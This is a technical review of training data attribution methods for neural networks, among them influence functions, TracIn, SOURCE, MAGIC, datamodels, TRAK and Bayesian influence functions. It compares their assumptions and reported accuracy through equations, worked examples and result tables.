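The gains seem to come largely from directions of low curvature. When the researchers kept only the high-curvature part of the solution on two image datasets, the scores dropped markedly. Heavy damping and early stopping both suppress the low-curvature directions, so some of the poor results in older work may reflect solving the equation inaccurately. The test is favourable, though, because its queries are mostly errors or margins on single test examples, which are simpler than a disposition spread over many prompts.

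### The charge of fragility

Koh and Liang showed that influence estimates could match leave-one-out retraining on an image network with 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tried a wider range of networks and got much worse results. They first tested a network trained on measurements of iris flowers, which was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a similar network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

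On handwritten digits, the network with 2,600 weights had a correlation of 0.87 for the test image with the highest loss, while the 50-layer ResNet-50 had 0.22. These figures cover only the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence. In a separate test on the small network, the match was much worse for training images of low influence. Weight decay did not always help. On small colour photographs, a network called VGG13 had a correlation of 0.73 without it and 0.63 with it. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

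Some of the fragility that Basu and colleagues reported came from how they measured the true effect of a training example. For an ImageNet photograph, they deleted it and continued training for two more passes through the data. When they continued for two passes with nothing deleted, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. The effect of deleting one photograph in 1.2 million is hard to detect against a change that large. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined both the method and the validation procedures used in these experiments.

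### Staying near the trained model

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate, but for a quantity other than the effect of retraining. Three differences accounted for most of the mismatch. Retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum from the one near the trained weights. Damping penalizes moving away from those weights, and ordinary retraining does not. If the original run stopped early, further training also keeps fitting all the other data. Errors from the linear approximation and the solver were comparatively small.

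They then wrote down the problem that damped influence functions do solve. Let $w_s$ be the trained weights, wherever training happened to stop. Upweighting example $i$ by $\varepsilon$ gives the objective

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} D_j(w, w_s) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_s\rVert^2$$

Here $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on training example $j$ has moved from the trained model's output. For the usual losses, using $D_j$ as the loss is equivalent to replacing the training labels with the trained model's predictions. Bae and colleagues call the minimising weights, as a function of $\varepsilon$, the proximal Bregman response function.

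This change of objective makes the derivation valid. At $\varepsilon = 0$ both penalties are zero at $w_s$, so the trained weights are a minimum even if training stopped early. The distance penalty makes that minimum locally unique. The Hessian of the objective at $w_s$ is exactly $G + \lambda I$, because the term that the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out is zero there. The damped formula is therefore the exact derivative for this problem, and the only remaining error comes from using that derivative to estimate the effect of a finite change.

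In the example with ten data points and $\lambda = 1$, the damped formula predicts that removing the point at 1 moves the weight from 0.1 to 0.055. This is close to the 0.053 obtained by solving the proximal problem in full. Retraining moves the weight to 0, however, and the damped formula predicts only about half of that change.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits. They deleted 20 randomly chosen training images, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with the true change, defined in three ways.

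| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further from $w_s$ | Proximal problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The entries are rank correlations. With 20 deletions, unrelated rankings would often correlate at 0.2 or more in either direction, so the values in the column for retraining from scratch are indistinguishable from zero.

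The high figures in the last column are weaker evidence for influence functions than they look. Bae and colleagues designed the proximal problem so that the damped formula would be its derivative, so close agreement shows that the linear approximation and the solver work well for one example at a time. They argue that common uses, such as finding mislabelled data, do not need an exact forecast of retraining. That is reasonable when the goal is a list of examples to check. But a developer who wants to know how a model would behave if bad advice had never been in its training set needs to predict the result of retraining, and close agreement on the proximal problem does not guarantee that prediction. The linear error also rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more of the data, so the approximation is less accurate for large deletions.

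More damping makes the equation easier to solve and the linear approximation more accurate, but it also makes the proximal problem less like retraining.

The reinterpretation has nonetheless become popular. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a remedy for the original formula's poor practical performance. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates of group influence against the proximal response instead of retraining, so a good result there is weak evidence of what retraining would do.

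### Later evidence on retraining

Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that the effect of removing a single training example can be predicted when it is averaged over enough runs. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects was close to zero. When they averaged both over hundreds of seeds, it approached 0.9, even though the original and retrained models did not share seeds. They made their predictions by differentiating through the training run, so the result is not direct evidence for influence functions. But it does show that a near-zero correlation on single runs, like those that contributed to the fragility debate, can arise from noise even when the attribution method is good.

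Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of handling curvature in language models trained from scratch: K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction; TrackStar, which builds its curvature matrix from compressed gradients; and plain gradient similarity. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions they tested, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so the curvature correction seems to be worth the extra computation. The eigenvalue correction brought no clear benefit.

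The best methods recovered grammatical constructions more often than facts. For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the same construction. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of K-FAC's top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of them. The model may have learned facts partly from such sentences, or the method may have matched the topic and missed the fact. Counting matches cannot distinguish between these explanations. All the models also came from a single seed. The result on facts is a reason for caution about tracing values, since a disposition is unlikely to be marked as clearly in the text as a grammatical construction.

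Even with a perfect inverse and any number of seeds, the formula gives an example the same influence whether the model saw it on the first day of training or the last, because it uses only the final weights. This is a problem for language models, which developers train in stages. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, point out that applying the formula to the combined data of two stages assumes that the final weights are optimal for both. After fine-tuning, a model may have partly forgotten its pretraining data, in which case the assumption fails.

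## Methods that follow or repeat the training run

Differentiating the training run can account for when an example appeared and what training followed it. The model's final parameters come from a long series of updates, and this method uses the chain rule to trace how a small change in one example's weight passes through all of them.

### Carrying a push forward

At step $t$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves the weights from $w_t$ to $w_t - \eta\nabla L_t(w_t)$, where $L_t$ is the average loss on that step's batch. Suppose example $z$ appears only in the first batch, which holds $b$ examples. Multiply its loss by $1+\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon = -1$ removes it, and let $r_t$ be the derivative of $w_t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$. After the first step,

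$$r_1 = -\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla\ell_z(w_0)$$

The second batch does not contain $z$, but the second update starts from weights that $z$ has already moved. Differentiating the second and third updates gives

$$r_2 = (I - \eta H_1)\,r_1, \qquad r_3 = (I - \eta H_2)(I - \eta H_1)\,r_1$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_t$ at $w_t$. If $z$ appears again in a later batch, it adds a new push, which the remaining updates carry forward in the same way. After $T$ steps, the influence on an observable is $\nabla\phi(w_T)^\top r_T$. Researchers call this unrolled differentiation. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

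In a direction with curvature $h$, each later update multiplies an early push by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, less than 0.01% of the push is left after 100 steps if the curvature is 1, but 99% is left if the curvature is 0.001. Later training therefore erases early pushes mainly in directions of high curvature.

One can run the calculation forwards alongside training, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do. This requires storing only the current $w_t$ and $r_t$, but each training example needs a separate calculation. Running the calculation backwards from the observable covers all the examples at once, but requires the weights from every training step. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling on a network with more than 300,000 weights.

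### TracIn

The simplest shortcut is to ignore the carrying forward and just add up the pushes. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, does this, and also takes the gradient of the observable at each step instead of at the end:

$$-\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla\phi(w_t)^\top\nabla\ell_z(w_t)$$

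Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. The original scores have the opposite sign, because a fall in loss is counted as positive. Pruthi and colleagues derived the formula by splitting the total change in a test loss into the changes at each step, then dividing each step's change among the examples in its batch. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the estimated change at a step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. In practice, they evaluate the formula at a few saved checkpoints, as if the example had been used in training at each one.

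TracIn therefore divides up a change that has already happened. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, contrasts this with methods that define influence as the effect of changing the training set. The earlier example with nine data points at 0 and one at 1 shows the difference. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and gradient descent runs on all ten points with a step size of 0.5. Without the point at 1, the weight would stay at 0, so the true effect of that point is the current weight.

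| Steps | True effect | Unrolled | Influence formula | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.144 |
| Many | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.090 | Grows without limit |

After one step, the influence formula's estimate is almost twice as large as it should be, because the formula assumes that training has finished. After three steps, TracIn credits +0.144 to the point at 1 and −0.056 to the other nine combined, which add up to the actual rise of 0.088. Both credits keep growing in magnitude after the weight has settled, because the points still pull it in opposite directions.

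Pruthi and colleagues defend their question by pointing to duplicates, since TracIn credits both copies even if deleting either one would change nothing. Their main test was to find wrong labels they had planted in a tenth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training photographs. They ranked each image by its influence on its own loss, and the first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions restricted to the last layer. They found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned those classes at different times.

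Success at detecting wrong labels is weak evidence that a method traces causes. *TRACEPROP* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that gradient attribution detected wrong labels no better than measuring the size of each example's gradient. *TRACEPROP* also reduces the overhead of collecting gradients by recording compressed versions during training. This added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a model with 1 billion weights, and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion.

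### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues keep the carrying forward but approximate it in bulk. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient, the average curvature and the step size as constant within each. In a direction of curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps multiplies any earlier push by about $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. The pushes that an example makes within the segment add up to its average gradient, divided by the number of training examples, times

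$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

In steep directions, the SOURCE multiplier is close to $1/\sigma$, the multiplier in the influence formula. In shallow directions, it is close to $\eta K$, because the number of steps limits how far the weights can move. The damped multiplier $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ behaves similarly if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, the SOURCE multiplier is 1.0, 6.3 and 9.95 at curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.001, and the damped multiplier is 0.91, 5.0 and 9.90. Damped influence functions are thus roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the right amount of damping depends on how long training lasted.

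With two segments, the method can separate two stages of training. To find how a first-stage example affects the final model, it takes the example's effect at the end of the first stage and multiplies it by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ in each direction, where $\sigma$ is the second-stage curvature in that direction. If $\eta K = 10$ in the second stage, the effect nearly vanishes in directions with curvature 1 but keeps about 90% of its size in directions with curvature 0.01. By this account, a pretraining document still influences a fine-tuned model through directions in which the fine-tuning loss has little curvature.

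SOURCE requires gradients and an EK-FAC curvature estimate at each checkpoint, so with the six checkpoints that Bae and colleagues used, it takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. It does not require a record of when each example appeared within a segment. On networks with 560,000 to 120 million weights, SOURCE had higher linear datamodeling scores than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions when each method used a single run. When Bae and colleagues averaged the scores over ten runs, SOURCE scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10.

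SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the influence formula's assumptions fail. On networks trained for only three passes through partly corrupted data, TracIn did better than influence functions, and SOURCE beat both. In another test, networks learned digits rotated by four different angles, then digits rotated by a fifth, and the researchers tried to trace the final behaviour to the first stage. In these harder settings, SOURCE with one run usually beat the other methods with ten. But both stages of the digit test taught the same task, so the change between them was much smaller than the change from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

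### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly by running the calculation backwards. It starts from $\nabla\phi(w_T)$ and multiplies by $I - \eta H_t$ at each step, which shows how sensitive the observable is to the weights at that point in training. Each use of an example then contributes $-\eta/b$ times the dot product of its gradient with this sensitivity. (For Adam, the optimiser that most language models use, the calculation also has to follow the optimiser's running averages.)

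The calculation avoids storing every step by using an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps a few checkpoints and reruns training from the nearest one to recover the weights in between. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY and applied it to models with up to 2 billion weights. The calculation for one observable takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to score recorded demonstrations for imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying them.

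To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained the model. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instruction data, it scored 0.97, and TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. Larger deletions lowered the scores. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with the same type of image network, where the scores were 0.91 for 1% deletions and 0.78 for 5% deletions. For a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, both scores were above 0.99.

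These figures aren't comparable with ASTRA's 0.6 on a similar network, because the retrained models here had the same starting weights and data order as the original. This removes the random variation between runs, so the question becomes how this particular run would have turned out on different data. That is the right question for explaining an existing model, but predicting the average result of retraining with new seeds requires repeating the calculation over several seeds.

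Still, the results are good evidence that linear response works for small random deletions when the derivative is accurate, so some of the other methods' low scores must come from poor estimates of the derivative. The tests used only losses on individual examples, so they do not show that MAGIC can predict a change in a broad disposition.

MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to the data weights, so that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes do not respond this way, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data in those steps. This matters less in fine-tuning, which already starts from a trained model.

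The amount of computation grows with the number of observables, but one backward calculation would be enough for a disposition like the one in the bad-advice experiment, because the scores for all the prompts add up to a single observable. Using a few calculations to get separate answers for many queries works much less well. When Chen and colleagues used 50 calculations for 500 queries, their best method scored 0.34 on the images and 0.39 on the stories at 1% deletion.

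### Datamodels and TRAK

With enough retraining, one can do without derivatives. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image they recorded the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then used linear regression to predict the margin from which training images were in the subset $S$:

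$$\phi(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

This fitted predictor is called a datamodel. For new random halves of the training set, its predictions had a correlation above 0.99, pooled over all test images, with the average margin of 100 retrained networks. The same set of trained networks can be used for every test image, but each of these small networks took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, and training a large language model a comparable number of times is infeasible.

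A coefficient $\theta_i$ measures the average effect of including example $i$ when the rest of the data is a random subset, whereas a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change to the full dataset. Suppose examples A and B are duplicates, and a behaviour has the value 1 if the model trained on at least one of them and 0 otherwise. If each is included independently with probability 0.5, the regression gives both a coefficient of 0.5. The behaviour can be extended smoothly to fractional weights $u$ and $v$ on A and B as $1 - (1-u)(1-v)$. Both derivatives are then zero at the full dataset, where $u = v = 1$.

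| Examples kept | Actual value | Linear fit | Prediction from the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The derivative exactly predicts the effect of deleting one copy but misses the effect of deleting both. The linear fit is somewhat wrong in every row, but it correctly predicts that deleting both lowers the value by 1. The fit also depends on the size of the subsets, and its coefficients fall to 0.1 if each example has a 90% chance of inclusion. Ilyas and colleagues likewise found that different subset sizes suited different kinds of deletion.

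The datamodels also predicted the effects of targeted deletions, which are a harder test than random ones. For groups of 10 to 1,280 images chosen by several rules, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite photographs. For about half of 300 test images, the datamodels predicted that removing a specific set of at most 250 training images would make retrained networks misclassify the test image on average. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of the predictions across the 300 images.

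Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, aim for similar predictions from far fewer models. They replace the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights, which turns a classifier into a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. After shrinking the gradients by random projection, they adapt a standard formula for the effect of leaving one point out of a logistic regression:

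$$\tau_i = g_z^\top(\Gamma^\top\Gamma)^{-1}g_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

Here $g_z$ and $g_i$ are the projected gradients for the query and training example $i$, the rows of $\Gamma$ are the projected gradients of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to example $i$'s correct label. Examples the model already classifies confidently therefore get small scores. The full method averages the parts of the formula over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

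Park and colleagues note that TRAK's formula for one model is an influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix. TRAK is therefore essentially a derivative method, and it accounts for finite changes to the data only by averaging over models trained on different subsets. In their tests, it matched the accuracy of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), however, a projection that is too small can shrink the scores of influential examples so much that they no longer stand out from unrelated ones.

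TRAK and EK-FAC have an advantage over MAGIC when there are many queries, because the compute they need hardly grows as queries are added. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC takes 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a single query on CIFAR-10, and that the other two are 20 to 100 times slower.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict how removing a training example would change the distribution of trained models. They train many models with different seeds, compute the response $r_T$ for each, and subtract it from that model's weights. The shifted models are approximate samples of what training without the example would produce. One can then compare the original and shifted distributions by their mean, variance, or Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

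They tested this on a network that predicts the strength of concrete. When they removed part of the data, the shifted models were closer to the retrained ones than the original models were, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance. On handwritten digits, they looked for training examples that change the spread of outcomes between runs but hardly change the average, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes. Such examples could matter for safety because if removing some data widened the spread of misalignment rates without changing the average, an unlucky seed could produce a much worse model.

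Their analysis also gives a new justification for influence functions. Near the end of a long run, averaging over batches from $n$ examples, the response follows

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H)\,r_t - \frac{\eta_t}{n}\nabla\ell_z$$

If the response settles, then $r_{t+1} = r_t$, which requires $Hr = -\nabla\ell_z/n$. Solving for $r$ gives the influence formula for one copy of the example. The loss does not have to be convex, because only the curvature at the end of the run matters.

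Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for runs that converge fast enough to a local minimum, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The gradient of $z$ must also have no component in directions of zero curvature, because its effects there would accumulate without fading. Even then, the response can keep a component in those directions that depends on the history of the run, and the influence formula omits this component. At a saddle point, where some curvature is negative, the updates amplify the response, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect it to diverge.

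In the concrete task, the correlation between predictions from unrolling and from influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and smaller steps brought the two closer. The missing component barely affected the predictions. These results support using influence functions after a long run on one dataset. They are much weaker evidence for using them after a short fine-tuning run, which may stop well before the response settles.

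Influence functions can also be derived without following a training run. Suppose the model's weights are sampled from a distribution in which probability falls exponentially as loss rises, and which is concentrated near the minima. Then shifting each sampled model by its influence function is the best first-order way to approximate the distribution for the altered data. Bayesian influence functions use a similar distribution, the posterior, but average over it directly.

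### What each method estimates

| Method | Change to the data | Model or models | Main assumptions | Data and checkpoints required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out or group retraining | Deletion of the chosen examples | New training runs | Enough runs to average out the noise | Training data; at least one full run per deletion |
| Influence functions, including ASTRA | Infinitesimal upweighting | The minimum near one trained model | Training reached a minimum, or the proximal problem is a good substitute | Training data; final checkpoint |
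| Gradient similarity | Infinitesimal upweighting | One trained model | Curvature is the same in every direction | Training data; final checkpoint |
| Activation scores, such as Vector Filter | None | One model | The direction represents the trait | Training data; one checkpoint |
| TracIn | None; it divides up the change that training made | One run | Steps are small, and the checkpoints represent the steps between them | Training data; several checkpoints and their step sizes |
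| SOURCE | Infinitesimal upweighting, in a chosen stage if desired | The average over data orders | Gradients and curvature are steady within each segment | Training data for each stage; about six checkpoints |
| MAGIC | Infinitesimal upweighting | One run with a fixed seed | Training responds smoothly to the data weights | Training data in its exact order; a repeatable run |
| Datamodels | Random subsets of a chosen size | The average over runs on such subsets | The effects of examples add up | Training data; up to hundreds of thousands of runs |
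| TRAK | Deletion of one example from a linearised model | The average over several trained models | The network is nearly linear in its weights, and the projection is large enough | Training data; final checkpoints of several models |
| Distributional attribution | Deletion, usually estimated from a derivative | The distribution over seeds | Those of the derivative method it uses | Training data; many runs |
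| Bayesian influence functions | Infinitesimal upweighting | A posterior, often confined to the neighbourhood of one checkpoint | The posterior resembles the models that training produces, and sampling covers it | Training data; one checkpoint |
| Susceptibilities | Infinitesimal shift toward a probe distribution | The same kind of posterior | The same as for Bayesian influence functions | Samples of training and probe data; one checkpoint |

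## Bayesian influence functions

Bayesian influence functions replace the single trained model with a posterior, a probability distribution over weights that gives more probability to weights with low loss on the training data. They estimate how the average of an observable under that distribution would change with the training data, and they require neither a Hessian nor a record of the training run.

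### From a derivative to a covariance

Write $\pi(w)$ for the prior, which expresses any preference among weights before seeing the data. The posterior is

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(w)\,e^{-\beta\sum_j \ell_j(w)}$$

where $Z$ makes the total probability one. If each loss is a negative log-probability, as it is for language models, then $\beta = 1$ gives the posterior of Bayes' theorem. Weights whose total loss is lower by 3 are then about 20 times as probable, if the prior treats them alike. Physicists call $\beta$ the inverse temperature, and a smaller $\beta$ spreads the distribution out.

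Now multiply the loss of example $i$ by $1+\delta$, so that $\delta = 1$ adds a second copy of the example and $\delta = -1$ removes it. The posterior average of $\phi$ is a ratio $N(\delta)/Z(\delta)$ of two integrals:

$$N(\delta) = \int \phi\,\pi\,e^{-\beta\sum_j\ell_j \,-\, \beta\delta\ell_i}\,dw, \qquad Z(\delta) = \int \pi\,e^{-\beta\sum_j\ell_j \,-\, \beta\delta\ell_i}\,dw$$

Since $\delta$ appears only in the exponent, differentiating multiplies each integrand by $-\beta\ell_i$. With angle brackets for averages under the original posterior, the derivatives at $\delta = 0$ are

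$$N' = -\beta Z\,\langle\phi\,\ell_i\rangle, \qquad Z' = -\beta Z\,\langle\ell_i\rangle$$

The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{d\delta} = \frac{N'}{Z} - \frac{N}{Z}\,\frac{Z'}{Z} = -\beta\big(\langle\phi\,\ell_i\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\ell_i\rangle\big) = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \ell_i)$$

The Bayesian influence function is the negative covariance, which equals the derivative per copy of the example. Multiplying it by $n$ gives the derivative with respect to the weight $\varepsilon$ in the average loss. Elliott and Murfet point out that this equality is exact for any posterior, however irregular the loss.

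Suppose that, among models drawn from the posterior, those that fit example $i$ well also tend to give harmful answers. Upweighting the example shifts probability toward these models, so the average rate of harmful answers rises. In the formula, a low $\ell_i$ goes with a high $\phi$, so their covariance is negative, and the minus sign makes the influence positive.

The derivation never differentiates $\phi$ with respect to the weights, so one could in principle use the misalignment rate itself as the observable, without the score-weighted gradient. But each model drawn from the posterior would have to generate new answers for a judge, which takes far more computation than evaluating a loss.

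### A magnet with a wall

This identity is the fluctuation–dissipation theorem from physics, with loss in place of energy. The simplest magnet is a single spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Without a field, it averages 0 and has a variance of 1. In a field of strength $h$, its average is $\tanh(\beta h)$, which has a slope of $\beta$ at $h = 0$. The slope is thus $\beta$ times the variance, and one could have found it by watching the spin flip without ever applying a field. (There is no minus sign because the field lowers the energy of the configurations it favours, whereas upweighting an example adds to the loss.)

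Interactions between spins also affect both the variance and the response. The total of 100 independent spins has a variance of 100. If all 100 always point the same way, the variance is 10,000, so the magnet responds to a weak field 100 times as strongly as independent spins would.

Elliott and Murfet used this to find hidden structure in the Ising model, a grid of spins in which neighbours have lower energy when they agree. They simulated a 20 × 20 grid and removed all but one of the spins in a column down the middle, which left a wall with a small gap. They then picked one spin in the left half and measured its covariance with the total spin of each half, using 20,000 samples at each temperature.

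At high temperatures, with $\beta$ below about 0.2, the spins were almost independent and both covariances were small. Around $\beta = 0.35$, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times the covariance with the right half, so the covariances alone were enough to identify which side of the wall the spin was on. Near $\beta = 0.44$, where the spins of a large grid begin to align as a whole, correlations spread through the gap and the ratio fell toward 1.

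In a second grid, a wall separated two regions on the right, and both were open to a third region on the left. At $\beta = 0.44$, each of six chosen spins had a covariance of roughly 25 to 41 with its own region. Spins in the two right-hand regions had covariances of 0 to 1 with the region across the wall and 11 to 16 with the left-hand region.

For attribution, examples take the place of the chosen spins, and a high covariance between two examples' losses suggests that the model handles both with the same weights. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for each task. Among 10,000 inputs, covariances between losses on different tasks clustered narrowly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. This fits the theory, which predicts zero covariance if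 the two tasks use separate weights, but Adam and colleagues did not independently establish that the weights were separate.

The result in the grid also depends on temperature. The same wall is invisible when the spins are too hot, obvious at a middle temperature, and invisible again near the transition. Kreer and colleagues suspect something similar in an image network, Inception-v1. For a photograph of a lemon, their method counted pictures of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC, the standard approximation to the inverse Hessian, counted them as harmful. They suggest both could be right if oranges help the network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

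### When the two influence formulas agree

In the earlier example with nine data points at 0 and one at 1, the summed loss is $5(w-0.1)^2$ plus a constant. With a flat prior and $\beta = 1$, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1. Write $w = 0.1 + u$. The loss on the point at 1 is then

$$\tfrac12(u - 0.9)^2 = \tfrac12u^2 - 0.9\,u + 0.405$$

The observable is $w$, and its covariance with this loss is $\tfrac12\langle u^3\rangle - 0.9\,\langle u^2\rangle = 0 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = -0.09$. The influence is therefore exactly 0.09 per copy, the same value the Hessian formula gives.

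The agreement is exact because the observable is linear in $w$ and the posterior is Gaussian. If the observable is instead the loss on the point at 1, the Hessian formula gives −0.081 and the covariance gives −0.086. The extra −0.005 comes from the $\tfrac12u^2$ term, which the Hessian formula omits. With a thousand data points in the same proportions, the posterior is narrower, and the extra term falls from 6% of the Hessian formula's value to 0.06%.

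Kreer and colleagues show that this holds in general when the Hessian is invertible. As the dataset grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the minimum, and its covariance matrix is the inverse Hessian of the summed loss. Expanding $\phi$ and $\ell_i$ around the minimum then gives

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_i) \approx -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_\phi H^{-1} H_i H^{-1}\big) - \dots$$

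where $H_\phi$ and $H_i$ are the Hessians of the observable and the example's loss. The first term is the ordinary influence function. It shrinks like $1/n$ and the second term like $1/n^2$, so the first dominates for large datasets.

When the Hessian is singular, the covariance can detect effects that the Hessian formula misses. For example, a model with output $w^2$, trained on ten points at 0 with the loss $\tfrac12(w^2 - x)^2$, has a summed loss of $5w^4$, which has no curvature at its minimum, $w = 0$. If the observable is the output and we upweight a new example at 1, both gradients are zero at $w = 0$, so the influence formula gives 0/0, and any damping turns this into zero. But the posterior also covers nonzero weights, and those with larger outputs mostly have a lower loss on the new example, so the Bayesian influence is about 0.02.

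Minimising the loss with a full copy of the new example gives an output of 1/11, or about 0.09, so zero is the wrong answer. The covariance gives the right direction but a much smaller change, because it describes an average over the posterior, while retraining finds a minimum.

### Sampling around one checkpoint

The full posterior of a neural network covers a vast number of different solutions, and nobody can sample from all of it. A developer also usually wants to know about one particular trained model. Kreer and colleagues therefore use a local posterior, which replaces the prior with a Gaussian penalty on distance from the trained weights $w^*$:

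$$p_\gamma(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the average training loss and $\gamma$ is the localisation strength. In a direction where the loss is flat, the weights spread around $w^*$ with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. To first order, the local version gives the damped influence formula, with damping $\lambda = \gamma/(n\beta)$ when the curvature is that of the average loss.

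To draw weights from this distribution, Kreer and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t$$

Here $L_B$ is the average loss on a random batch, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for every weight. The gradient pulls the weights toward low loss, the second term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. One run of the sampler is a chain, and each saved position is a draw. Researchers run several chains, often discard an initial burn-in period, and at each draw record the observable and the loss on every training example. The sample covariances between these losses and the observable give all the influence scores at once.

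In the ten-point example with the full data and no localisation, a step of $\epsilon = 0.02$ moves the weight a tenth of the way to 0.1 and then adds noise. The variance settles at 0.105 instead of 0.1, so the estimated influence would be 0.095. A step ten times smaller gives a variance of 0.1005, but successive draws are almost identical, so the chain has to run about ten times as long to give the same information. Steps above 0.4 make the chain diverge.

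The settings in Kreer and colleagues' experiments were:

| Setting | ResNet-9 retraining | Pythia-14M retraining | Pythia run times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains × draws | 4 × 100 | 4 × 300 | 4 × 500 |
| Step size $\epsilon$ | 0.00001 | 0.000002 | 0.000005 |
| $n\beta$ | 200 | 800 | 30 |
| Localisation $\gamma$ | 10,000 | 50,000 | 300 |
| Implied damping $\gamma/(n\beta)$ | 50 | 62.5 | 10 |

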